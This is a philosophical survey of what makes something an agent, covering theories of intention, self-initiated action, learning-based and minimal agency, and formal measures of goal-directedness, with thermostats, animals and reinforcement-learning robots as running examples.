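Her desires were much the same from Monday to Thursday, but her decision on Monday changed what she had to think about. She now had to solve the problem of the van, and the tournament was no longer an option. She could rationally want to spend Saturday in both places, but she couldn't rationally intend to, since she knew it was impossible. She also didn't have to judge that helping her brother was the better choice. This is a problem for Davidson's later view, because if an intention were only a judgement that an option is at least as good as the others, she could have intended both.

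According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these constraints are useful because people don't always have time to think when they have to act, and because they need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. For example, Ruth's brother can rely on her on Tuesday only if she won't reconsider her plans from scratch on Wednesday.

One objection is that a bad decision should not create a reason to carry it out. If Ruth decided to rob a bank, that wouldn't give her a reason to buy a mask. Bratman agreed that intentions don't add reasons in this way. It is irrational, though, to intend the robbery, believe that it requires a mask, and not intend to get one. Ruth can avoid this irrationality by giving up the robbery.

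It is less clear how plans fit with intentional action in general. Someone who catches a ball thrown without warning seems to act intentionally without a plan. Bratman also denied that a person who does something intentionally must have intended to do exactly that. Suppose a girl at a fair throws a ball with each hand at two tins, knowing that the stall is rigged so that only one can fall. If she knocks over the left tin, she does so intentionally. But if she had intended to knock it over, she would equally have intended to knock over the right one, and she knew that she couldn't do both. Bratman concluded that she intended only to try for each. Hugh McCann complained that this leaves too many intention-like states. His complaint is reasonable, but the alternative is to accept that people can intend two things they know they can't both do.

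### Does belief require language?

The standard theory applies only to beings with beliefs and desires, or something like them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought that such states require language, so only humans have them.

Davidson argued for this in two steps in his 1982 essay "Rational Animals". First, a being that has beliefs must also have the concept of a belief. If a woman thinks there is a coin in her pocket and finds the pocket empty, she is surprised, and Davidson held that she can be surprised only if she recognises that her belief was false. Second, she can get the concept of a false belief only by communicating with other people. By comparing her responses to the world with theirs, she learns that things may not be as they seem to her.

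The first step is the doubtful one. A dog that barks up a tree, finds no cat there and goes to look behind the shed appears to correct a mistake without thinking about beliefs. Davidson could say that the dog merely changes its behaviour, but he would then have to say the same of a one-year-old who looks for a ball in the wrong drawer. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff argued that people may attribute such states to animals whenever doing so best explains the animals' behaviour. That standard excludes some cases because, as Kim Sterelny has pointed out, a drive, which need not represent anything, sometimes explains an animal's behaviour as well as a desire would.

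### The thermostat again

Suppose the room cools to 18°C and the textbook's thermostat switches the heating on. In the thin sense of "agent", that is an action.

On Anscombe's account, a thermostat's switching on is not an intentional action. If somebody asks why it switched on, the answer is that the reading fell below 19 degrees, which is a cause. "To keep the room warm" gives the owner's reason for installing it. The thermostat has no view of what it is doing that could make sense of switching on. This is more important than its inability to answer the question, because cats can't answer either and Anscombe discusses intention in animals.

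On the standard theory, the thermostat fails the first condition, since it has no desires or beliefs. But suppose somebody insisted that the reading was a belief that the room is cold, and the switching point a desire for warmth. The second condition would then hold, because the reading causes the command. So, apparently, would the third, because it does so by the same reliable route every time, with no nerves to interfere. The case against the thermostat therefore rests entirely on the first condition. Davidson would say that it fails because the thermostat has no language. Allen and Bekoff's test gives the same result for another reason, which is that beliefs and desires explain nothing here that the two switching points don't. (Daniel Dennett set a more generous test, based on prediction.)

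The thermostat's stored bit looks slightly like an intention in Bratman's sense, because it keeps the heating on while the room warms from 19 to 21 degrees. But the thermostat never had to decide what to do, and the bit does not lead it to look for ways to achieve a goal or to rule out other plans. The air-traffic program OASIS comes much closer to having such an intention, because it kept to a landing order and worked out how to achieve it.

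Frankfurt's account gives the least certain result for the thermostat. If the owner opens a window, the thermostat makes up for the lost heat, so its behaviour is purposive. The behaviour of an eye's pupil is purposive too, and Frankfurt did not count it as action, but his reason was that the person whose pupil it is does not guide it. A thermostat has nothing apart from its mechanism that could guide its behaviour or fail to. A spider can use the same legs to chase a fly, flee from a bird or climb around a stone, so it makes some sense to distinguish the spider from any one of the mechanisms inside it. Nobody can draw that distinction for a device that only switches a heater on and off, and this is probably the best reason for a follower of Frankfurt to deny that a thermostat acts.

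## Must an agent start its own actions and have goals of its own?

Many people would say that a thermostat isn't an agent because it only reacts when the room cools, whereas an agent starts its own actions. "Self-initiated" can mean at least three things: that the agent itself causes the action, not merely events inside it; that the agent endorses the motive it acts on; or that the goal is the agent's own and not a designer's. An addict who hates his craving has a goal that no designer gave him, but he doesn't endorse it, so these demands need separate tests.

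### Causation by the agent

According to the standard theory of action, people act when their desires, beliefs and intentions cause a movement in the right way. Some philosophers object that this theory describes only events happening inside a person, while the person does nothing. In 1964 Roderick Chisholm discussed Aristotle's example of a man who moves a stone with a staff. Events in the man's brain move his hand, his hand moves the staff, and the staff moves the stone. Chisholm held that the man himself causes the events in his brain, and that nothing causes him to do so.

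In agent-causation, the cause is a lasting thing, such as a person, rather than an event or state in that person. Timothy O'Connor's 2000 version gives reasons a larger role. They incline people towards some choices, but the person still produces the intention.

The usual objection to agent-causation, which Davidson pressed in 1971, is that it explains nothing. Suppose someone asks how a man set off the events in his brain. If he did it by doing something else, that other act needs explaining too. If he did nothing else, saying "the man caused it" seems only to repeat that he did it.

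The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further objections. C. D. Broad thought that agent-causation made the timing of actions mysterious. If a man, and not some change in him, causes a stone to move, it is hard to see why it moved at noon and not at eleven, since he was there all morning. Randolph Clarke pointed out that things have their causal powers because of their properties. A hammer breaks a window because it is heavy and moving fast, and the hammer itself seems to contribute nothing beyond these properties.

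Agent-causation is a poor test for agency, because nobody knows what to look for inside a person, let alone a robot, to find out whether it has the power to cause actions in this way. This is a problem even if defenders are right that every theory has to take some causal powers as basic.

David Velleman rejected agent-causation but thought that its supporters had noticed a real gap. In a 1992 paper, he imagined meeting an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had hardened over the previous weeks into a decision to end the friendship, and that this decision made his replies harsh. His mental states caused what he said, but it seems to him that his resentment was speaking and he wasn't. Velleman writes that such states do not "add up to the agent's being involved".

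Velleman therefore looked for a motive that nobody can disown, and that could for this reason play the role of the agent. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Someone who asks whether to follow that desire is looking for a reason, so the desire is already motivating them.

Alfred Mele replied that no desire could be the agent, since agents deliberate and decide and desires don't. On his view, the human agent is simply the human being who acts, and the standard theory was never meant to describe people at their best. Mele also distinguished taking part badly from not taking part. This seems right about the quarrel, because the man owes his friend an apology, which would make little sense if he had taken no part in it.

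### Standing behind a motive

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt described an addict who hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug, and he also wants to abstain. These are first-order desires, meaning desires to do things. He also has a second-order desire, meaning a desire about his desires. He wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. When the desire for the drug moves him instead, he takes it against his will. Frankfurt compared him with a "wanton" addict, who has the same two first-order desires but doesn't care which of them moves him.

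Frankfurt counted small children and all non-human animals as wantons. But he was asking what makes something a person, and his example of the unwilling addict shows that this differs from asking what makes it an agent. The addict intentionally finds the money, rings a dealer and measures out the dose. If agents had to endorse their motives, the addict would stop being an agent whenever he gave in to his craving.

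Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire. If the addict's craving doesn't represent what he really wants just because he has it, it is unclear why his wish to be rid of it would. He might also have a third-order desire to be less puritanical about drugs, and the series could continue. Frankfurt had said that a decisive commitment ends the series, but Watson thought it arbitrary to stop there. Watson instead distinguished wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racket without seeing anything good in it.

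A software example supports Watson's complaint. A programmer could add a routine that monitors a chess engine's search and reduces the weight the engine gives to attacking. The engine would then have a state about its own states, but hardly anyone would conclude that it endorsed its defensive play.

Michael Bratman argued that long-standing policies, such as a policy of never treating a craving as a reason, have the authority to speak for the agent. These policies help keep a person's life coherent over time, which a passing second-order desire does not. This may well be a better account of self-government, but accounts of self-government are not tests for agency.

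### Can learning give a system reasons of its own?

The hardest requirement for a machine to meet is that its goal be its own. A satnav has a represented goal, its destination, but the driver chose it.

Fred Dretske's paper "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999) proposes a way for a system to acquire reasons of its own. Dretske held that behaviour is action only if thought governs it. A thermostat has an internal state that occurs at low temperatures, but that state switches on the heating only because an engineer connected it to the heating. The scarlet gilia, a wildflower, changes colour at the height of summer. Something in the plant must register the season, but it triggers the change because of natural selection, not because of anything that happened to the individual plant.

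A bird that learns to eat red pellets is different. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's conditions for its pecking to be an action:

1. An internal state of the bird goes with a feature of its surroundings, in this case red pellets.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with red pellets.

The bird's visual state now leads to pecking because of what that state indicated in the bird's own past. So what the state is about helps explain what the bird does.

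Daniel Dennett asked why learning should achieve this when evolution and design cannot. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, answers that a system comes to own the mechanism behind its behaviour by learning, as its designers give up control. In Räz's example, a simple game, an attacker shows an arrow before moving left or right, and a program has to block the attacker by moving the same way. Nobody tells the program what the arrows mean, so it has to learn this from its rewards.

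Butlin accepts that learning is necessary but thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures by comparing its answers with the correct ones. Some of its internal patterns correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connected them to the label "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

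Butlin adds that the learning must be sensitive to what outputs lead to. AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Reinforcement learning can produce this. In Q-learning, for example, the system corrects its estimates of future reward using the error

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the old estimate for the action just taken, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action available next. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

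Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for opening a locked cupboard and nothing for fetching the key. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction adds half the error. The first time it opens the cupboard, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening rises to 5. The next time it fetches the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and its estimate for fetching rises to 2.25. Fetching the key still earns no reward, but the robot now tends to fetch it because the key lets it open the cupboard.

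On Butlin's account, the robot is an agent. A copy trained by imitation to respond exactly as the robot does would not be one, because its training did not depend on the results of its actions. Butlin accepts that two systems can behave identically while only one is an agent, because whether a system has a goal depends on its history. Readers who think agency depends on what a system can do now will find this hard to accept.

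Butlin also argued that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their predictions during training do not affect their next input. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train many models on multi-step tasks, and those models would probably qualify as agents.

But learning seems to have given the robot only its own means, not its own goals. It learned that keys are worth fetching, but its designer decided that an open cupboard was worth 10. Dretske's bird is in much the same position, since it learned which pellets to eat but did not choose what would taste good. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in artificial neural networks. Dretske's argument is a weak reason for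 treating the robot differently from the bird.

### Minimal agency

Another approach looks for the source of a system's goals in the way it keeps itself going. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, begin with what many definitions share, which is that an agent does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in an environment. They turn this into three conditions for minimal agency, or agency without mental states:

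- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that an observer does not have to draw the line.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the active source of what happens between it and its environment, at least some of the time.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates that interaction according to a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet.

Asymmetry is the hardest of these to define. It can't just mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor will statistics always reveal it. Someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move through the air in nearly the same way. In slightly simplified notation, Barandiaran and colleagues write:

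d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

*S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. In the third, which holds only for a while, the agent can change some of the conditions, *p*. When the diver pushes off, her muscles change the conditions from those in which solid ground holds her up to those in which she falls. The person who slips makes no such change. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that modellers often have some choice about what to count as a condition.

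They apply the three conditions to several cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Meets a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if this benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
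| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The bacterium passes because its chemistry continually rebuilds it, including the membrane that separates it from the water. That chemistry also makes some things good for the bacterium and others bad, since it will break down without food and some substances would poison it. It tends to move towards higher concentrations of food by changing how its flagella rotate. It has no map of the water and registers only whether the concentration is rising or falling, so it doesn't need to represent a goal.

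On this view, existing machines are not agents. A robot's parts stay together because somebody bolted them together, not because of anything the robot does. Its standard of success also comes from outside. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only optimises "an externally fixed function" is not a model of agency. Longin, who found that every kind of AI system met these conditions, must have read them much more loosely.

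The Stanford Encyclopedia interprets Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency as requiring metabolism, but they say that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. They require a network of processes that keep one another going and would each run down without the others. A network of habits might qualify if each habit survived only through activity that the others supported.

Barandiaran (2025) argues in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that self-maintaining systems give rise to a distinctive kind of causation by agents. This would give Chisholm's idea a biological basis, but Clarke's objection still applies, because a cell's powers seem to come from how its parts are arranged.

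In *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009), Tyler Burge gives a rival account of simple agents. He takes an action to be coordinated behaviour by a whole organism that serves its natural functions, such as eating, finding its way or mating. A paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating tiny hairs, can therefore act, even though it has no beliefs and perceives nothing in Burge's sense. Digestion also serves a function, but it isn't an action because only part of the animal does it. The norms for action are natural because an animal can eat or find its way well or badly whether or not anyone has a view about it.

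The two accounts differ over a salmon that swims upriver to spawn and then dies. Burge can easily count the swim as an action, because reproducing is one of the things that salmon do. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent's behaviour to help maintain some of the processes that make it up, and this journey wears the salmon out. They could say that each stroke keeps the salmon going long enough for the next, but that makes survival sound like the purpose of the journey. It is hard, on Burge's account, to decide when the whole animal is behaving and not just a part of it. A sneeze, for example, involves much of the body, but few people would call it an action.

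### Do goals from outside count?

Speakers at the Montreal symposium of May 2026 applied these ideas to trained systems. As Facal reports, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that AI agents interact and adapt, but that people assign their goals, whereas agency in the philosophical sense involves pursuing one's own ends. Clémence Bergerot, a doctoral researcher at Humboldt University in Berlin, used criteria close to those of Barandiaran and colleagues. She found that reinforcement learning meets all of them in rudimentary form, because the system has a boundary, affects its environment and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. But designers fix the boundary and the goal and limit what the system can do. Bergerot concluded that such systems have agency-like capacities to varying degrees.

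She also discussed empowerment, which replaces a particular goal with a measure of control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) defines it as the greatest influence an agent's actions could have on what it later senses. If a robot in an open room can move in four directions, and each leads to a different sensor reading, its empowerment over one step is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a locked cupboard where every move leaves it in the same place, its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A robot that seeks empowerment will therefore avoid the cupboard without being told to. Bergerot objected that this strengthens the system's influence on its environment by moving attention away from goals. One could add that a designer still decided that the robot should seek control.

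Barandiaran told the symposium that current AI may be a form of intelligence without agency. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes systems like ChatGPT the opposite way, as agency without intelligence. They disagree less than their wording suggests, because by "agency" Floridi means little more than the ability to act without outside control.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues in detail that ChatGPT does not produce or maintain itself, that its hardware persists whether or not the model runs, and that people wrote the error function that defines success in its training. The paper is less certain about asymmetry, meaning whether the model is the source of its own actions. The model starts only when somebody prompts it, but its output then becomes part of its input, and with tools and memory it can partly direct what it does next.

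Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, whose goals also come from biology, upbringing and other outside influences. A woman may become a doctor because her parents were doctors and praised her whenever she bandaged a doll, but the ambition is still her own. If an outside origin disqualified a goal, nobody would have goals of their own.

This is a strong reply to Cossette-Lefebvre, at least if his objection is about where the goals came from. It is weaker against Barandiaran, because *Defining Agency* already allows norms to come from society, provided that the individual adopts them and is then affected by success or failure. The objection to machines is that nothing is at stake for them. A chess program, for example, can lose a thousand games without any threat to its continued existence.

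A model's existence depends on its results, since developers delete models that perform badly, but that alone doesn't make good performance the model's own goal. A farmer may slaughter a cow that gives too little milk, yet a high yield isn't the cow's own goal, because the cow does nothing to regulate its yield. Most models likewise do nothing to keep themselves in existence. The contrast isn't perfectly sharp on the biological side either, since some bacteria survive for years as dormant spores, doing almost nothing to maintain themselves.

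Sebo or Butlin could also deny that an agent needs anything at stake. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin argues that reinforcement-learning systems already satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. The robot with the key keeps trying to get the cupboard open and can fail, and for some purposes that may be all we need to know. But the stricter view explains why success would matter to the robot itself. It also gives engineers something definite to try to build, such as a robot whose habits fade unless it exercises them and which acts to maintain them. Such a robot might be an agent by Barandiaran's standard, even though somebody built it and no part of it is alive.

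## Is there a fact about whether a system is an agent?

Barandiaran, Burge and Butlin disagree about what makes something an agent, but they all treat agency as a fact about the system that doesn't depend on the observer. Other writers think calling something an agent is at least partly a choice about how to describe it. The dispute goes back to an argument about whether thermostats have beliefs.

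### Beliefs about the temperature

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", credited a simple thermostat with three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). The thermostat has no opinion about other matters, such as the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo.

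McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and he offered the example "partly as a provocation". His reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines apply better to complicated ones. A programmer may have a program's full listing but be unable to observe its present state, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly to help. It may be quicker to suppose that the program has a false belief and look for the cause. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. Both guesses were wrong. A valve had stuck, so a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't".

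Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, objected that a theory of mind has to distinguish minds from thermostats. He held that the study of the mind starts with facts such as people having beliefs and thermostats lacking them, so a theory that gives beliefs to a "hunk of metal on the wall" is false. He said he was asserting this without argument. He also required the difference between minds and other things to be intrinsic to those things. If it depended on the observer, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

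Searle wrote that if McCarthy were right, "the mind is everywhere", but McCarthy's rules for ascribing beliefs don't have that result. McCarthy preferred the most economical set of beliefs that accounts for what a system does, which for a stone is no beliefs at all. He also found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats. Someone who follows these rules can't ascribe a mind to a hurricane at will. But the rules only identify useful descriptions, and Searle wanted to know which descriptions are true.

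### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett thought that usefulness and truth are closer together here than Searle allowed. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, which he often illustrated with a chess computer:

- **The physical stance** uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. One could predict the computer's next move by following the currents through its circuits.
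- **The design stance** assumes that the thing works as its designers meant it to. Someone who knows the program can predict the move without knowing anything about the circuits, unless the machine is broken.
- **The intentional stance** treats the thing as having beliefs and desires, and expects it to act rationally on them. An opponent expects the computer to take an undefended queen because it wants to win and knows that the queen is undefended.

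Anyone can take the intentional stance towards a falling stone and say that it wants to reach the ground. But *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that this wish doesn't explain why the stone falls in a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the path directly. The paper reports that Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact to which the intentional stance can usefully apply.

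Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour, not just convenient fictions. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them point by point. For example, if a grid of ten thousand dots forms five black bars, apart from a few strays, describing the bars and then the strays takes far less space than listing every dot, and the bars are there even if nobody notices them. Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would foresee the exact finger movements that placed an order, but they would miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

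McCarthy had already used a similar example, set in the computer game Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off by a simple rule. He imagined robots built out of these cells, which know the rule and how their world began. They still couldn't predict one another by simulating everything, because the simulation would run more slowly than the world. He claimed, without proof, that a successful robot would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others. If he was right, the intentional stance is useful even to someone who knows all the physics.

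Realists about the mind object that successfully predicting a system's behavior doesn't show what is inside it. Searle agreed that people would credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person and they knew nothing more about it. But suppose they found a man inside, who received meaningless symbols from the robot's sensors and sent others to its motors by following a rule book. The robot would be as predictable as before, yet Searle thought people would now see it as an "ingenious mechanical dummy". Dennett could answer that the beliefs belong to the whole robot, and the man is only a part of it, like a neuron in a brain. People who don't already share Searle's intuition have little reason to accept his verdict.

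The complaint is harder to dismiss in the case of the two robots that roll to a charging point, only one of which uses a map. A follower of Dennett can say that blocking the corridor would reveal the difference, but that helps only an observer who thinks of doing so. Someone who had examined the robots' programs would already know which one uses a map.

### An agent or a device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A "device" converts inputs into outputs by a rule, while an "agent" acts to achieve a goal. Each kind starts with a probability of one half. If *M*_d is the probability that the device hypotheses gave to the observed behaviour, and *M*_g is the probability that the agent hypotheses gave to it, then by Bayes' rule

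*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d)

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device picks each move based on its previous move and what is in front of it. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from some mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles, the device hypotheses predicted its path far better than the agent hypotheses did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was hard to reach.

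The result also depends on which hypotheses the researcher includes. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. If agents had to stick to one goal, the triangle was more likely to be a device than an agent. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the triangle was almost certainly an agent, based on the same movement.

They didn't run the calculation on a thermostat, but they describe it as "on the knife edge". The descriptions "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo also just reacts to the current position, but describing its mechanism would take a huge list of numbers, while the description "it wants to win" is short.

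### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this calculation considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe behaves ideally for stopping the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

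Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can try to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it tries to go left, its chance is only 0.3, so it should go right. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse is an agent, it will start going left. It will also change direction if the ice gets so slippery that it usually ends up on the side it wasn't aiming for.

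The same method can separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. A policy usually can't adapt after training ends, but the policy and the training process together can.

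Including the creation process makes the test very easy to pass. A carpenter would have cut a doorstop differently for a different door, so the doorstop and the carpenter together would also count as an agent, even though only the carpenter adapts. Kenton and colleagues reply that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This is a good reason to study the factory to predict what next year's thermostats will do, but it hardly makes a thermostat already on the wall more of an agent.

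*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of "functional agency" on their definition, but acknowledges that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to one another.

### Scoring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or not. They also criticise *Discovering Agents* because its method requires the modeller to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". The same causal model can contain an agent when these variables are labelled and no agent when they aren't.

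Their score measures how much better an observer can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The goal-based prediction allows for incompetence. For each level of success that a system could have, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, and they use whichever of these predicts the system best. The score is the average of

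ln(probability from the goal-based prediction) − ln(probability from random guessing)

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives "towards" a probability of 0.8 and "away" 0.2. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

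MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss thermostats, but the same calculation works for them. Suppose a room is equally likely to be too cold or too hot, and that it becomes comfortable only if the heating goes on when it is cold or off when it is hot. Here are the scores of four thermostats for two possible goals:

| Thermostat | Goal concerns the room's comfort | Goal concerns whether the heater is on |
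|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.69 | 0 |
| Wired backwards | 0.69 | 0 |
| Stuck on | 0 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |

The backwards thermostat scores as high as the working one because it makes the room uncomfortable every time, which is just as unlikely to happen by accident. The stuck thermostat makes the room comfortable half the time, no better than chance, but it gets the maximum score if the observer chooses a goal that fits its fault.

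MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. A low score might only mean that the variables left out what the system was pursuing. Any system that never acts randomly gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so they see little point in scoring a language model by the text it outputs. Easy goals also provide weak evidence. When they lengthened the target area in a simulated world from one square to three, the score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 16.8, even though the agent behaved optimally in both cases.

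### A test of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) think that we shouldn't use behaviour to judge whether a system is an agent, since even the best poker player can lose through bad luck. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, they sort systems into three classes. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of their activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all are. They place some thermostats in Class I and others in Class II, so none of these thermostats is an agent.

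But it isn't always clear what counts as changing a rule. A program that learns by altering stored numbers has changed its rule if the numbers are part of the rule, but if they are part of its memory, it is still following one fixed rule for updating and using them.

The four tests give different answers for a thermostat:

| Test | What it compares | Result for a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Predictions from a goal and predictions from a mechanism | Borderline |
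| Kenton and colleagues | Policies before and after a change in what actions do | Not an agent, unless its creation process counts too |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Predictions from a goal and random guesses | Anything from zero to full marks, depending on the goal |
| Kagan and colleagues | Fixed rules and rules that change | Not an agent |

### Why behaviour never fixes a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what reward a system is pursuing from its behaviour. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described a basic difficulty, which Abel and colleagues call one of the field's classical results. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. If nothing earns a reward, every policy earns a total of zero, so every policy is optimal. A mouse that runs to the cheese, a mouse that runs away from it and a mouse that falls asleep all maximise this reward.

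Even after constant rewards are ruled out, the same behavior can fit several goals. A mouse that always runs to the cheese might be after the cheese or the square it is on. An experimenter could separate these goals by moving the cheese, but some goals lead to different behavior only in situations that nobody has tried. Behavior also depends on skill, so a chess player who loses every game might be a hopeless player trying to win or a brilliant one trying to lose. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that even a preference for simple explanations doesn't settle such cases.

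Researchers therefore have to add a principle of their own. MacDermott and colleagues use a score that is always zero for the zero reward, because a goal that ranks all outcomes equally predicts behaviour no better than random guessing. It is sensible to require that an explanation predict better than chance, but that requirement doesn't come from the mouse's behaviour.

### Abel and colleagues on frames

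Abel and colleagues think that the same thing is true of agency in general. They claim that any measurement of a system's agency has to be relative to a "reference frame", meaning a set of prior choices. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for minimal agency, which they split into four, and argue that each one depends on such a choice:

1. **Individuality.** Somebody has to choose the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and most agents have several plausible ones. Jiang's work on boundaries shows that important quantities can change with this choice.
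2. **Source of action.** A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its movement, while a wall that collapses under a wrecking ball does not. But a test for this depends on which variables the researcher puts into the causal model. Kenton and colleagues accept this about their own test. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, their method will take the mouse's position to be its goal.
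3. **Normativity.** Every system that produces outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock fits the goal of "convincing all observers that it is a rock". To dismiss these goals as meaningless, one needs a further principle.
4. **Adaptivity.** A working thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, so in one sense it adapts. In another sense it doesn't, because it always responds to the same readings in the same way. The answer depends on which changes count.

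Since an agent must meet all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the reference frame too. They call their argument purely philosophical and say they offer neither an exact definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof.

A proof would have to rule out systems that count as agents in every plausible frame, and the argument doesn't do this. On sources of action, it claims only that "there exist cases" in which two plausible choices of variables give opposite results, and its claim about adaptivity covers only "many" systems. Even if an observer always needs a frame, changing the frame might not always change the answer.

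Barandiaran and colleagues would also reject the claim about individuality, at least for bacteria, since a bacterium maintains its own membrane no matter where a biologist draws its boundary.

### Are all frames equally good?

Agency could depend on a frame of reference and still be a property of the system, though Kagan and colleagues object that it would then be a property of someone's perspective instead. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking forward through a train might move at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 41 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and a figure of 5 metres per second relative to the train would be wrong. Similarly, once an observer has chosen the room's comfort as the possible goal, the stuck thermostat scores zero, whatever score the observer would prefer.

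Unlike frames for speed, frames for agency can be better or worse. The train and the track are equally good frames for speed because the laws of physics work the same way in both. But if "it wants the room to be at 20°C" means anything when said of the broken thermostat, it suggests that the thermostat will respond when somebody opens a window, and it won't. "It wants to send this signal" avoids that false prediction, but "it always sends this signal" predicts just as much without mentioning a want.

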